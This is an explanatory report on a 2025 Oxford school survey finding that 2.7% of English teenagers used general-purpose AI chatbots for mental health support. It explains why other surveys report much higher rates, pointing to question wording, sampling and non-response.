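# Teenagers' use of AI chatbots for mental health support: the 2025 OxWell survey of 24,132 students in England

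## What did the survey ask, and what did it find?

Of 24,132 secondary school and college students in England surveyed in spring 2025, 662 (2.7%) reported using a general-purpose AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, for mental health support in the previous year. A little over half of the users who rated the support called it helpful. Nearly all had also had help from somewhere else, and close to two thirds said they would have liked more help.

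The figures come from the OxWell Student Survey, which the University of Oxford runs in English schools and colleges. Hannah Okechukwu, Holly Bear, Mina Fazel and Emma Soneson, of the university's Department of Psychiatry, published them in *npj Mental Health Research* on 27 October 2026, in a paper titled *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*. They wanted to know where chatbots fit among the other places a teenager might turn for support. A chatbot could be a sensible way of looking for help online, a stopgap for a student who needs clinical care and is not getting it, or a harmful substitute for that care. They call their analyses exploratory, meaning that they looked for patterns and did not test a prediction.

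Okechukwu, an academic clinical fellow, told the psychology news site PsyPost that news stories about young people coming to harm during heavy chatbot use prompted the work, along with a sense that policymakers had little evidence to go on (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*). Okechukwu wanted "the real numbers" on how many young people use chatbots for mental health support, who they are, and whether chatbots replace other help.

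The 2.7% prevalence is the share of students in Years 7 to 13 (mostly aged 11 to 18) who reported using AI chatbots for mental health support in the past year. It includes any such use, so a student who once asked ChatGPT about exam nerves counts the same as one who confided in it every night. A different group, period or wording would give a different number, and some surveys have produced far higher ones. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* gives a figure of one in four for 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales.

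### What counts as a general-purpose chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI that its makers built for many tasks, but not for mental health care. OxWell gave students ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that developers train on vast amounts of text to produce human-like replies. A student can ask one for help with chemistry homework and then describe a panic attack in the same window. Okechukwu and colleagues point out that people outside the companies know little about what, if anything, clinicians contributed to these products, or whether the built-in responses to a user in crisis are clinically sound.

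Companion chatbots, such as the characters on Character.AI, use similar technology, but companies sell them as friends, partners or fictional personalities.

Therapy and wellness apps are a separate category because their makers designed them for emotional problems from the start. Slides hosted by the FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, divide these apps by what their makers claim. If a maker claims that an app can diagnose, treat or cure a disorder, the maker must show that it is safe and effective before the FDA clears it. The slides list no chatbot known to have been cleared. Apps whose makers promise only to ease stress or improve wellbeing do not have to meet this requirement. Some of these, such as Woebot, are based on established psychological theories and had specialists among their developers, while the makers of others disclose much less about what their apps contain.

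These boundaries are not settled. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) covers general-purpose chatbots and wellness applications. It counts companion chatbots as general-purpose, according to *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, a response by the Jed Foundation, a US youth mental health charity. Under OxWell's wording, students who had confided in a Character.AI character had to decide for themselves whether it belonged with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and they may well have decided differently from one another. The 2.7% is therefore best read as a figure for the mainstream assistants, with an unknown number of companion users included or left out.

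### The OxWell survey

OxWell began as a school survey run by public health staff in one English local authority, who wanted to know more about local pupils' needs and behaviour, including self-harm. They had been surveying schools for over a decade before the Oxford team joined in 2019. *Study protocol* (Mansfield, Puntis and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2019 pilot, which collected answers from 4,290 pupils in 36 Oxfordshire schools. It also lists the survey's aims, which were to measure how common poor mental health is, track how it changes, learn how pupils look for help and what they think of that help, and identify opportunities for schools to help.

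The 2025 survey was the fifth wave. Each wave questions whoever is in the participating classrooms at the time and does not follow the same children from one wave to the next, a design that researchers call repeated cross-sectional. It can show that two things go together in a population. It is poor at showing which came first. Mina Fazel leads the project, and its core money comes from a regional arm of the National Institute for Health and Care Research, the public funder of health research in England, with contributions from local authorities and others. (The university's own pages disagree about the survey's size. The University of Oxford's psychiatry department counts over 120,000 responses since 2019, while the University of Oxford's *OxWell Student Survey*, a summary for the regional funder, has over 170,000.)

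Students filled in the questionnaire online during the school day, without giving a name, date of birth or address. The researchers hoped that anonymity would lead to franker answers on subjects such as self-harm. White, Patel and Fazel report in *The OxWell Student Survey 2025* that they cut the survey from 45 minutes in earlier waves to about 15, though it still had 73 to 90 questions for secondary and college students. Of the 32,102 of these students who agreed to take part, 24,132 reached the section on mental health support, and they make up the sample for the chatbot paper.

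The chatbot option was new. *Networks of care for the modern adolescent* (White, Soneson and Fazel, 2024) analysed the 2023 wave using a list of 18 types of support, which ranged from parents and school counsellors to helplines, websites and anonymous strangers online but did not include AI. OxWell therefore has no earlier figure to compare with the 2.7%.

### The four questions

The paper has four research questions, and the survey handled each one simply.

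The researchers measured chatbot use by whether students had ticked "AI/LLM platforms (e.g. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot)" as a source of mental health support in the past year. The option was part of a long list that also included family, friends, teachers, doctors, specialist services, helplines and social media. OxWell did not ask students what they did with AI.

The second question was how helpful the support had been. Students who ticked the AI option could choose "unhelpful", "neither helpful nor unhelpful" or "helpful". There was no follow-up question on what the chatbot had helped with.

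For the third, on unmet need, the researchers used a survey question about whether students would have liked additional mental health support in the last year from any of a list of sources. They counted students as having a perceived unmet need if they chose anything other than "No, I did not want additional support". The question covers all the help a student had that year, so someone who was happy with ChatGPT but had been waiting months for a counsellor would count.

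Finally, the researchers examined whether students used chatbots instead of other help or in addition to it. They hadn't asked students this directly, so they sorted the 662 users by the most formal kind of other help each had ticked. The categories, from most to least formal, were health services and social care (formal), school or community support (semiformal), friends and family (informal), other online sources, and no other help. A girl who had used ChatGPT, talked to her mother and seen a GP would be in the formal group.

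The first three research questions each had a second part, about which students were most likely to use chatbots, find them helpful or want more support. To answer these parts, the authors ran statistical models with ten student characteristics, including ethnicity and loneliness.

### The results

| What the researchers counted | Students | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year | 662 | 24,132 | 2.7% |
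| Rated that support helpful | 324 | 580 | 55.9% |
| Rated it neither helpful nor unhelpful | 182 | 580 | 31.4% |
| Rated it unhelpful | 74 | 580 | 12.8% |
| Wanted additional support from any source | 410 | 649 | 63.2% |
| Had at least one other kind of support | 610 | 662 | 92.1% |
| Had formal support from health or social care | 305 | 662 | 46.1% |
| Had no support besides AI | 52 | 662 | 7.9% |

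Only the top row describes students in general. The rows below it describe chatbot users, a group of 662 at most. For example, 410 teenagers wanted more support, which is 63.2% of the users who answered.

In *OxWell 2025*, the survey team's summary for schools and local authorities, Fazel and Patel report that 44% of the secondary and college students had turned to a parent for mental health support in the past year, 34% to friends, 12% to social media and 9% to GPs. AI, at 3% after rounding, was level with online communities and slightly behind helplines (5%) and official websites (4%), which Fazel and Patel place among the least used sources in the whole survey. By this measure, chatbots were a minor source of support in early 2025, but students used them only a little less than some services that exist to provide it.

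The 92.1% figure for "other support" includes other online sources, so some of the 610 had turned to a website or social media but to no one they knew. The figure for formal support is less ambiguous. Almost half of the chatbot users had also been in contact with health or social care services during the year. Okechukwu told Dolan it was surprising that so many chatbot users had other help and so many wanted more.

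### Why the denominators differ

Of the 662 users in the table, 580 rated helpfulness and 649 answered the question about wanting more support, because students could skip questions. According to White and colleagues, the survey required students to answer only the year group question and three consent questions. Staff read out a script telling students they could skip anything, and an on-screen message repeated this before the sensitive sections. Okechukwu and colleagues calculated each percentage from the students who had answered that question.

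Missing answers hardly affect the result for the question on additional support. Whatever the 13 students with no answer would have said, the share among all 662 users would be between 61.9% and 63.9%. The 82 missing ratings create more uncertainty. The share of all users who found the chatbot helpful could be anywhere from 48.9%, if none of those 82 students did, to 61.3%, if all of them did. "Just over half" is a fair summary of the students who answered, but it is not certain that a majority of all users found the chatbot helpful.

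The questions on chatbot use and other help have no such gap, because students answered both by ticking boxes. The 24,132 includes everyone who reached the section, and students who left the AI box empty count as non-users. These non-users will include a few students who had used a chatbot but preferred not to mention it.

The models that compare groups of students include even fewer people (22,659 for use, 541 for helpfulness and 601 for wanting more support) because they exclude anyone with a missing answer on any of the ten characteristics.

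### A 2026 paper about early 2025

Most schools ran the survey between 24 February and 28 March 2025, and six finished in April or May. The question covered the past year, so a student who answered in March 2025 was reporting on the months since March 2024. The paper came out about nineteen months after most students answered, and Okechukwu and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that the share has grown from 2.7% since then.

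News coverage mostly passed over this and drew opposite messages from the same numbers. On 12 November 2026, Sandle (2026) presented the study in Digital Journal as the arrival of something new, under the title *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*. Seventeen days later, Dolan's headline on PsyPost began "Few teens". "Few" is fair for one student in 36, but the present tense that follows treats a figure from early 2025 as current. "Becoming" may well be true, but it describes a trend, and a single survey wave with a new option cannot show one. Neither headline gives a head teacher much idea of the scale, which at 2.7% would be 27 students in a secondary school of 1,000.

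## How well do the 24,132 students represent England's teenagers?

The 24,132 students resemble England's pupils in ethnic mix, but the sample was not random. It leans towards younger students, and most of them go to school in Oxfordshire or around Liverpool. The 2.7% figure is a reliable count of these students' answers but a rougher estimate for the country. It is good enough to distinguish 3% from 25% on this question, but probably not 2.7% from 4%.

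### From invitation to answer

The survey team recruited schools mainly through local authorities (the councils responsible for education in their area), which invited every local school. Okechukwu and colleagues also recruited through a multi-academy trust (an organisation that runs several state schools) and a group of further education colleges, which mostly teach students over 16. Of the 32,102 students who agreed to take part, White and colleagues count 17,432 in Oxfordshire and 7,403 in Merseyside, the county that includes Liverpool. Together, these two counties account for 77% of the students. The others attended a handful of schools and colleges elsewhere in the south and north-west, and none were in London, the Midlands or the North East.

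It is hard to say how many schools turned down the invitation. Researchers could not work out a school participation rate for the 2023 wave because councils had made the first contact, according to *Intersectional inequalities in childhood maltreatment and adolescent emotional problems in England*, and the 2025 wave relied on councils too. In the 2019 pilot, 36 of 383 Oxfordshire schools took part, or about 9%, although Mansfield and colleagues estimate that 85% of the invited pupils in those schools did the survey. A low rate matters if willing schools differ from the rest. Head teachers may be keener to sign up if they are already worried about pupils' mental health, or if they have built up a good counselling service and want to see how it is doing.

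Parents of students under 16 received information at least a week before the survey and could opt their child out. The student also had to agree. Students aged 16 and over decided for themselves. The team prefers this arrangement to requiring a parent's signature because surveys that require one tend to lose vulnerable children. However, the researchers' opt-out records are incomplete because schools kept the lists and did not pass on the numbers in 2023, as *Exploring the Relationship Between Public Social Media Accounts, Adolescent Mental Health* explains.

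In 2025, 36,169 students logged in. The researchers removed 103 from four institutions, two outside mainstream education and two that had barely engaged with the survey. Another 3,964, or 11% of the remaining log-ins, did not consent, which left 32,102. White and colleagues describe these 3,964 as students who did not complete all three consent questions, so some may have refused and others may have closed the page. In the 2023 wave, which included primary pupils in the same count, 3.5% declined, and the reason for the difference is unclear. A further 7,970 students consented but stopped before the section on mental health support, leaving 24,132.

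### How the sample compares with England

Of the 24,132 students, 50.7% were girls, 44.7% were boys and 2.7% were trans or gender diverse. The rest were unsure or preferred not to say. The average age was 14.0. Students in Years 7 to 9 made up 55.7% of the sample, but would make up about 43% if all seven year groups were the same size. Only 3,233 students in Year 11, the year of GCSE exams, agreed to take part, compared with 6,145 in Year 9.

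The sample closely matches England's teenagers on ethnicity. The last column below comes from the January 2025 school census, and all three columns leave out students with no recorded ethnicity.

| Ethnic group | Agreed to take part | Reached the AI question | State school pupils in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66.5% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| Asian | 14.0% | 14.0% | 13.9% |
| Mixed | 6.8% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
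| Black | 6.6% | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| Other | 6.0% | 5.5% | 2.5% |

The census column includes primary schools, but this should make little difference. According to Explore education statistics' *Schools, pupils and their characteristics*, the government's annual release, 37.8% of secondary pupils belonged to a minority ethnic group in January 2025, and so did 38.0% of pupils overall. (That definition counts everyone except White British pupils, so nobody should set it against the 32% of OxWell students who were not White.)

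The sample is less typical in wealth. Of the 32,102 students, 35% attended a school or college in the least deprived fifth of areas in England, and 14% attended one in the most deprived fifth. In OxWell's state secondary schools, an average of 19.4% of pupils qualified for free school meals, which the government offers to children from low-income families. White and colleagues compare this with 24.6% nationally, but that figure covers pupils of all ages in January 2024. By January 2025, it had risen to 25.7%.

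If pupils on free school meals used chatbots for support at twice the rate of everyone else, raising their share of the sample from 19.4% to 25.7% would move the overall figure from 2.7% to 2.9%. The bigger worry is differences that no census records, such as how freely a school lets pupils use AI or how long pupils wait to see a counsellor.

### What chance can and cannot explain

OxWell is a non-probability sample. In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random, with a known chance of selection for everyone in the population, so they can calculate how far the result is likely to stray from the truth. *Patterns of help‐seeking for mental health problems in 1001 self‐identified neurodivergent adolescents*, based on the 2023 wave, calls OxWell a convenience sample and warns that it may not represent England's 11- to 18-year-olds.

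A sample of this kind can still show that a behaviour exists and how common it was in the schools that took part. It can also support comparisons between groups of students, provided that the reasons these schools took part did not distort the results for one group more than another. Applying the 2.7% to England as a whole also requires assuming that students elsewhere behave much like these. Researchers sometimes adjust for known differences by giving more weight to the kinds of student a sample has too few of. Mansfield and colleagues planned for such weights, but the published 2.7% does not use them.

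The standard error of a proportion measures the uncertainty that comes from chance, or how much the proportion would vary between random samples. It is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.00105 when p is 0.0274 and n is 24,132. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 3.0%.

That interval is calculated as if the 24,132 students were sampled independently, but they came in clusters from 49 schools and colleges. Students at the same school hear about the same apps, follow the same rules on AI and have the same school nurse, so the 500th student from one school adds less information than the first student from a new one. The usual correction multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of students per school, here about 490 on average, and ρ is the share of the variation in chatbot use that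 lies between schools. If ρ were just 0.01, a value chosen for illustration, the interval would be about 2.4 times as wide, running from 2.2% to 3.2%.

Even the wider interval covers chance alone. Doubling the number of Oxfordshire schools would narrow it without telling anyone more about Birmingham.

### The students who stopped early

A quarter of the students who agreed to take part never saw the AI option. About 1,290 had dropped out by the question on age, near the start. The survey began with wellbeing and covered topics such as sleep and school life before mental health, so a slow reader or a class that started late could run out of time. Others may have stopped because they were bored or uncomfortable.

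Students who left the survey early were not very different from the rest on the characteristics they had reported. Boys made up 47.0% of the consenting students who gave a gender and 44.7% of those who reached the AI question. The share of Black students also fell slightly, as the table shows, and the balance of year groups hardly changed. But students in distress might have been more likely than others to abandon a survey about mental health, and these characteristics might not reveal that. If those students were also heavy users of chatbots, the 2.7% figure would be too low.

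We can calculate a limit on this. If we assume a rate for all 32,102 students, we can multiply it by that total and subtract the 662 known users to find how many of the 7,970 early leavers would have to be users. Two of the rates below come from other surveys: 13.1% from a US survey of February and March 2025 that Okechukwu and colleagues cite, and 25% from the Youth Endowment Fund.

| Rate among all 32,102 | Early leavers who would have to be users |
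|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 13.1% | 44% |
| 25% | 92% |

Early leavers would need to have used chatbots at 16 times the rate of the students who stayed to bring OxWell's figure up to 13.1%, and at 34 times the rate to bring it up to 25%. Neither is believable. If the 3,964 students who did not consent are added to the early leavers, 34% of the combined group would have to be users to reach 13.1%, and 70% to reach 25%, so missing students still don't plausibly explain the gap.

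A smaller error is quite possible. If early leavers used chatbots at twice the rate of the others, the figure for all 32,102 students would be 3.4%. If they used them at just over four times the rate, it would be 5%. The survey can't rule out either figure, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this kind of error.

### Pupils who were not in the room

The calculation covers only students who logged in. Fazel and Patel say school surveys also tend to miss others, including pupils who were absent that day or had stopped attending, and some who find an online questionnaire hard because of a learning or language difficulty. (OxWell was available only in English.) They warn that these groups may have greater needs than the students who answered.

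The absence figures support them. Among the secondary and college students who took part, 9% had missed 16 or more days since September, compared with 18% of those with a likely anxiety or depressive disorder. Distressed pupils were therefore probably overrepresented among those at home on the day of the survey. Because distressed students in the sample were more likely to use chatbots for support, the true figure should be above 2.7%, though perhaps not by much. If a tenth of all pupils were missing for reasons like these and they used chatbots at three times the rate of the others, the overall figure would be 3.3%.

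Many excluded children go to alternative provision, which also teaches pupils who cannot attend an ordinary school because of illness or other reasons. The final sample had no schools recorded as alternative provision after the team removed the two non-mainstream schools. Explore education statistics lists 16,643 pupils in state-funded alternative provision, compared with 3.67 million in state secondary schools. Even if half of the pupils in alternative provision relied on a chatbot, the national share would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. The survey also could not reach home-educated children. Missing these two groups matters less for the headline figure than for understanding the teenagers in them. A child with no school counsellor or form tutor may have more reason to turn to a chatbot, but OxWell has no data on whether these teenagers do.

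### Whether students told the truth

OxWell is anonymous even at login, because all students at a school use the same link. However, they answer in a classroom, with a teacher present and friends at the next desk.

In *Are Adolescents Sensitive About Sensitive Data?*, Soneson, Fazel and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 17,729 students who reached the last page of the 2023 OxWell survey, which asked about five worries over privacy and data use. Of these students, 46.0% had at least one worry. The most common, at 31.1%, was that an adult at school would see their answers, and 21.4% did not believe the survey was confidential. Of the students with a worry, 29.2% said it had stopped them from answering with complete accuracy. That is 13% of everyone who reached the page, or 21% if "prefer not to say" is counted as a yes.

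These numbers are large for a survey built around anonymity, and they leave out students who gave up earlier or refused to start. Soneson and colleagues found that students with worries had higher depression and anxiety scores than those without, so the students with the most to say about mental health support may be the most guarded. But the survey did not ask which answers were inaccurate or in what way, so the 13% cannot be used to correct the results of the AI question.

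Students would have had to hide their AI use on a very large scale to account for the gap with other surveys. Of the users who reached the question, 89% would have had to leave the AI box empty if the true rate were 25%, or 79% if it were 13.1%. Yet 13% of students in the same survey reported that they had harmed themselves, which is surely harder to admit than asking ChatGPT for advice.

False answers can also inflate the count, and even a few make a visible difference when the behaviour is this rare. In the 2023 data, the researchers judged that 93 of the 17,729 students had given an answer about gender that was probably a joke or a misunderstanding. If the same proportion of the 2025 sample had ticked the AI box for fun, that would be about 127 students, nearly a fifth of the 662 who ticked it.

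A student could also leave the box empty because they did not think of talking to ChatGPT about exam stress as "mental health support".

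## Why do other surveys find far higher rates of use?

In a Youth Endowment Fund survey of teenagers in England and Wales, 25% reported using AI chatbots for advice or support, nine times OxWell's 2.7%. The fund's survey began seven weeks after most OxWell schools had finished. The main reason for the gap is probably that the two surveys asked about different things. Teenagers go to chatbots for plenty of advice that they wouldn't call mental health support, and they could count it when answering the fund's question. Differences in age, timing and the products given as examples explain a little of the gap, and the way the fund recruited its teenagers may explain more.

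### How the Youth Endowment Fund ran its survey

The Youth Endowment Fund is a charity that works to keep children out of violence, and its yearly survey is mainly about violence. The 2025 survey was the first to include detailed questions on mental health. Savanta, a market research company, surveyed 10,835 teenagers aged 13 to 17 online from 16 May to 2 July. The fund's technical report, *Children, violence and vulnerability 2025* (2025), gives the method and the full list of questions.

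Savanta recruited through commercial panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. It reached 13- to 15-year-olds only through a parent, who answered a few questions about the household and then handed the phone or computer to the teenager. It aimed to recruit half of the 16- and 17-year-olds through parents and half directly. It also sought a fixed number of teenagers of each age, gender, ethnic group, region and social class, in line with the 2021 census. Black teenagers, Londoners and teenagers from poorer households were hard to find, so Savanta kept the survey open for longer than planned.

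Of 34,800 attempts to start the survey, software flagged 5,661 (16%) as duplicates or possible bots. Savanta later threw out another 4,109 responses, mostly because people had given the same extreme answer to every question in a set (2,531) or had given suspicious answers, such as ages that did not match (1,316).

The fund then weighted the remaining answers to bring the sample closer to the census. This changed little, because the quotas had already made the sample similar to the census. The largest change was to social class: weighting cut the share of teenagers from middle-class households from 54.8% to 50.0%.

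Quotas and weights of this kind can't correct for differences between families who join survey panels and families who don't. The fund and advisers from University College London tested extra weights to account for people who had dropped out or whom Savanta had turned away. The panel a person came from affected these weights more than anything else. The fund didn't use them because they would have given a few teenagers far too much influence over the results. It is still confident that its national estimates are unbiased, but that confidence seems too strong for a sample of panel volunteers.

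OxWell's sample was not random either. Unlike the fund's survey, it does not cover every region of England and Wales, but it includes whole classes, and many of those students would never have joined a panel.

### The two questions

| | Youth Endowment Fund | OxWell |
|---|---|---|
| What the question covered | "Online or digital sources of advice or support" | Sources of mental health support |
| Time limit | None | Past year |
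| AI option | "AI chatbots (e.g. ChatGPT, character.ai, earkick)" | "AI/LLM platforms (e.g. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot)" |
| Other options | Websites, forums, apps, paid online therapists, helplines | Family, friends, school staff, doctors, specialist services, helplines, websites, social media |
| Ages | 13 to 17 | Mostly 11 to 18 |
| Setting | In private, mostly on phones | In class |

In its press release, the Youth Endowment Fund describes the 25% as teenagers who used AI chatbots for mental health support in the past year. The survey question does not use the words "mental health" or specify a time period.

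The fund can reasonably reply that the context made the subject clear, because the question came at the end of a block that opened with a notice about mental health, and the teenagers had just answered questions about their moods, self-harm and any conditions they had. But the list of conditions included ADHD, autism and speech difficulties, so a boy who used ChatGPT to organise his homework because of his ADHD could fairly have ticked the box. The 54% of teenagers who neither had nor suspected a condition skipped the follow-up questions about treatment and went straight from the list of conditions to a question about "advice or support".

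The results suggest that many of the teenagers read the question broadly. According to the Youth Endowment Fund's *Mental health and experiences of violence* (2025), 53% of all the teenagers had used at least one of the digital sources, as had 67% of those with the most difficulties on a standard questionnaire. If that group is the 26% whose scores were high or very high, about 48% of everyone else had used one too. The difference between 67% and 48% is small for a question about mental health support. In OxWell's 2023 wave, White and colleagues found that 42.7% of students with raised depression and anxiety scores had received support from any source, compared with 17.7% of the others.

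### Timing, age and products

Growth in use can't explain the gap. The midpoints of the two surveys were about three months apart, so the share of teenagers using chatbots for support would have had to double roughly every four weeks. Chatbot use has grown fast, but not at that rate. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a report by the British online safety organisation Internet Matters, found that the share of children who had used ChatGPT for any purpose rose from 23% to 43% over 18 months.

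The missing time limit should make only a slight difference. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, so most teenagers who had ever used it for support by mid-2025 had probably done so recently. The time limit could explain the whole difference between the two figures only if 89% of the fund's chatbot users had stopped more than a year earlier.

Age may matter more, because over half of the OxWell students were in Years 7 to 9 and the fund surveyed nobody under 13. There is a limit to how much, though. Even if all 662 OxWell users had been in Year 10 or above, they would have made up only 6.2% of those older students. (Older American teenagers and young adults do use chatbots for this more, and that affects another figure often set beside OxWell's. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, found a rate of 13.1% among 12- to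 21-year-olds, but 22.2% among those aged 18 and over, which leaves about 8% for those aged 12 to 17.)

The fund's examples included the companion chatbot Character.AI and Earkick, an app made for mental health, so the fund probably counted some users of companion chatbots whom OxWell missed. But Internet Matters found that only 8% of children aged 9 to 17 had ever used Character.AI. Even if all of them had used it for support and OxWell had missed every one, the OxWell figure would still be below 11%. Students may also have found "AI/LLM platforms" harder to understand than "AI chatbots", particularly in Year 7, although the ChatGPT example must have helped.

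None of these differences comes close to explaining the gap by itself, but their effects multiply. If age, the time limit and the examples each raised the fund's figure by 30%, together they would increase a rate of 2.7% to about 6%.

### Classrooms and online panels

The fund asked teenagers to answer somewhere private, but this doesn't seem to have made them much franker than OxWell students, who answered in a classroom. In the fund's survey, 14% reported harming themselves in the past year, compared with 13% in OxWell. The comparison is inexact because the questions were not identical and the fund's teenagers were older on average.

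The self-harm figures also help address the opposite worry, that careless or fake respondents inflated the fund's result. Savanta's checks must have missed some of them. If OxWell's 2.7% was right for genuine teenagers, and careless respondents ticked the AI box half the time, the careless ones would have to make up 47% of the final sample to produce the fund's 25%. If they had also picked at random from the three possible answers on self-harm, and genuine teenagers had reported it at OxWell's rate, about 23% of the sample would have reported self-harm, well above the fund's 14%.

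The panels could still have raised the figure, because families who answer surveys on their phones probably use more digital services of every kind, and neither the quotas nor the weights accounted for this.

The results for websites are consistent with that, since they also show a large gap. NTD's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a news report on the fund's survey, gives 22% for websites about health, mental health or wellbeing. Fazel and Patel's figure for official websites in OxWell is 4%. (Chat groups and forums are harder to compare, because the fund's option included those on social media, which had its own box in OxWell.) The fund's figure is between five and six times OxWell's for websites and nine times for AI. If whatever raised the website figure raised the AI figure by the same factor, anything specific to AI, such as the mention of Character.AI,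 would account for a further factor of only about 1.7.

The figures for website use don't show whether the panels or the wording raised the rates, because the fund's option was also broader than OxWell's and included sites about physical health. An online survey that offered children both a narrow option and a broad one helps separate the two effects.

### How much the wording matters

Internet Matters surveyed 1,000 children across the UK, aged 9 to 17, in April and May 2025. The 638 who had used a chatbot chose from a list of reasons for wanting to chat with one. Only 3% of them picked "emotional help or therapy" (about 2% of all 1,000 children), while 23% picked "seeking advice" (about 15% of all 1,000).

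This is the best evidence that wording is the main cause. An online survey produced a figure as low as OxWell's with narrow wording, but when the same children answered a more broadly worded question in that survey, the figure was more than seven times as high and much closer to the fund's.

The comparison has weaknesses. The 3% represents about 19 children, so with sampling error alone, the true share of all children could be from about 1% to 3%. "Therapy" is also a stronger word than "support", and some children in the sample were only nine.

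Children told Internet Matters that they had sought advice on subjects ranging from what to wear to mental health and sex. One 14-year-old girl used a chatbot when she didn't know how to word a message, so she could truthfully have ticked the AI box in the fund's survey but not the one in OxWell's. But some children who would never choose the word "therapy" may still have been looking for comfort. Among the chatbot users, 12% talked to one because they had nobody else to speak to, four times as many as chose emotional help. OxWell's narrow question will miss some of these children, so its figure may well be too low as a measure of how many teenagers turn to chatbots when they are unhappy.

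OxWell's own surveys show how much the choice of question can affect the result. The 2023 survey asked students whether they had "tried to ask for support for a mental health problem" from each source. White and colleagues counted those who then received it and found that 27.0% had received support from anyone, including 13.9% from a parent or carer and 2.6% from a GP. Helplines and online sources were each below 1%. In 2025, students instead reported where they had accessed mental health support, and 44% selected a parent, 9% a GP and 5% a helpline.

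It is very unlikely that the share of teenagers confiding in their parents tripled within two years. The schools changed between the waves, and some of the rise may be real, but the new question is the more natural explanation. A teenager can count talking to a parent about a bad week as support without having a "mental health problem" or asking for anything. The 2025 wording was therefore broader than the 2023 wording, under which the AI figure might have been even lower.

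Definitions matter just as much in studies of chat logs. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. Under a strict definition, which required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, 0.21% were about mental health. When they counted any conversation that touched on mental health, the figure was 4.90%, 23 times as high.

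These figures are shares of conversations, not people, and the collection was not a sample of teenagers. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that about a third of the conversations the classifier had labelled as mental health were not about mental health. But both definitions were applied to the same conversations, so differences in sample, timing or honesty can't explain the gap.

Okechukwu and colleagues explain their low figure slightly differently. They note that many surveys start with AI and list mental health as one use among several. OxWell started with mental health support and listed AI as one source among several, which they think may have produced a more conservative estimate.

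OxWell presented AI in a list of sources of support, unlike some surveys, but the fund's survey did the same. Asking about AI first also doesn't reliably produce a high figure. Internet Matters started with AI and found that 2% of children used it for emotional help. The range of uses a question covers seems to matter more than whether the survey starts with AI or with support.

The other options on the list could still have affected students' answers. In the fund's survey, the alternatives were all digital or by phone, and ChatGPT fits easily beside an app or a forum. OxWell's list also included parents, doctors and specialist services, and next to those, typing a few questions into ChatGPT may not have felt like support. The length of the list may also have mattered. White and colleagues warned that students in the 2023 wave might have lost interest as they worked through the options.

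### Other surveys of young people

EU Kids Online (2026), another survey often cited in this debate, was run by a European research network and covers 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries. The UK took part only in separate interviews, not the survey. The researchers explained what generative AI was, then asked children what they had used it for in the past month. They give a single figure of 15% for two uses: getting advice on physical health and fitness, and sharing worries to get support. The figure therefore includes children who only wanted a training plan. It is also calculated without children who skipped the question or said they didn't know, which raises it slightly.

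Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families on media and technology, surveyed 1,060 US teenagers and found that 72% had used AI chatbots as companions. Its figure for emotional or mental health support is much less well known. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 12%, but doesn't specify whether that is 12% of all the teenagers or only of those who used companions.

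| Survey | Use that it counted | Fieldwork and period covered | Ages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Endowment Fund | Advice or support | May to July 2025, no time limit | 13–17 | 25% |
| EU Kids Online | Fitness and health advice, or sharing worries | April to November 2025, past month | 9–16 | 15% |
| Internet Matters | Seeking advice | April to May 2025, no time limit | 9–17 | 23% of chatbot users, about 15% of all children |
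| Common Sense Media | Emotional or mental health support | April to May 2025 | 13–17 | 12% |
| OxWell | Mental health support | February to May 2025, past year | 11–18 | 2.7% |
| Internet Matters | Emotional help or therapy | April to May 2025, no time limit | 9–17 | 3% of chatbot users, about 2% of all children |

The highest figures come from the questions that describe use most broadly, even though the highest figure in Europe's school-age survey covers only a month. Common Sense Media's 12% fits this pattern less well, because its wording is close to OxWell's but its result is more than four times as high. American teenagers may use chatbots more for this purpose, and the survey was about AI companions, which companies design for personal conversation. The 12% figure is a reason not to attribute the whole gap between OxWell and other surveys to wording.

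### Pooling the surveys

Bodner and colleagues searched Google, Google Scholar and PubMed in August 2025 and April 2026, and included 19 surveys and studies of people of all ages. They report that estimates of the share of AI users who use it for mental health support range from 3% to 70%, with a pooled figure of about 27%. They say an exact estimate is impossible while surveys define mental health support differently or don't define it at all.

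The two ends of the paper's 3% to 70% range measure different things, and neither is the share of AI users who seek mental health support. For the 3%, the paper cites an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, which found that 2.9% of conversations were emotional in nature. Because this is a share of conversations, a person who used Claude every day for work and twice a year for comfort would hardly affect it, but a survey would count them as someone who uses AI for comfort. For the 70%, the paper cites the Common Sense Media report, which is also the source of its 12% figure.

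Not all the surveys behind the 27% are limited to AI users, either. The 13.1% from the American survey of 12- to 21-year-olds is a share of all young people, whether or not they use AI. Another survey covers only adults who have a mental health disorder and use language models, and 49% of them used the models for support.

The 21% average for young people depends heavily on which figures are included. It matches the mean of four: 12% from Common Sense Media, 13.1% from the American survey, 23% from Internet Matters, and 36% from the security company Norton. The Internet Matters figure is for advice, and using its 3% figure for emotional help instead would lower the average to 16%. The Norton figure comes from parents reporting on their children's use of AI for emotional support or companionship, and leaving it out as well would lower the average to 9%.

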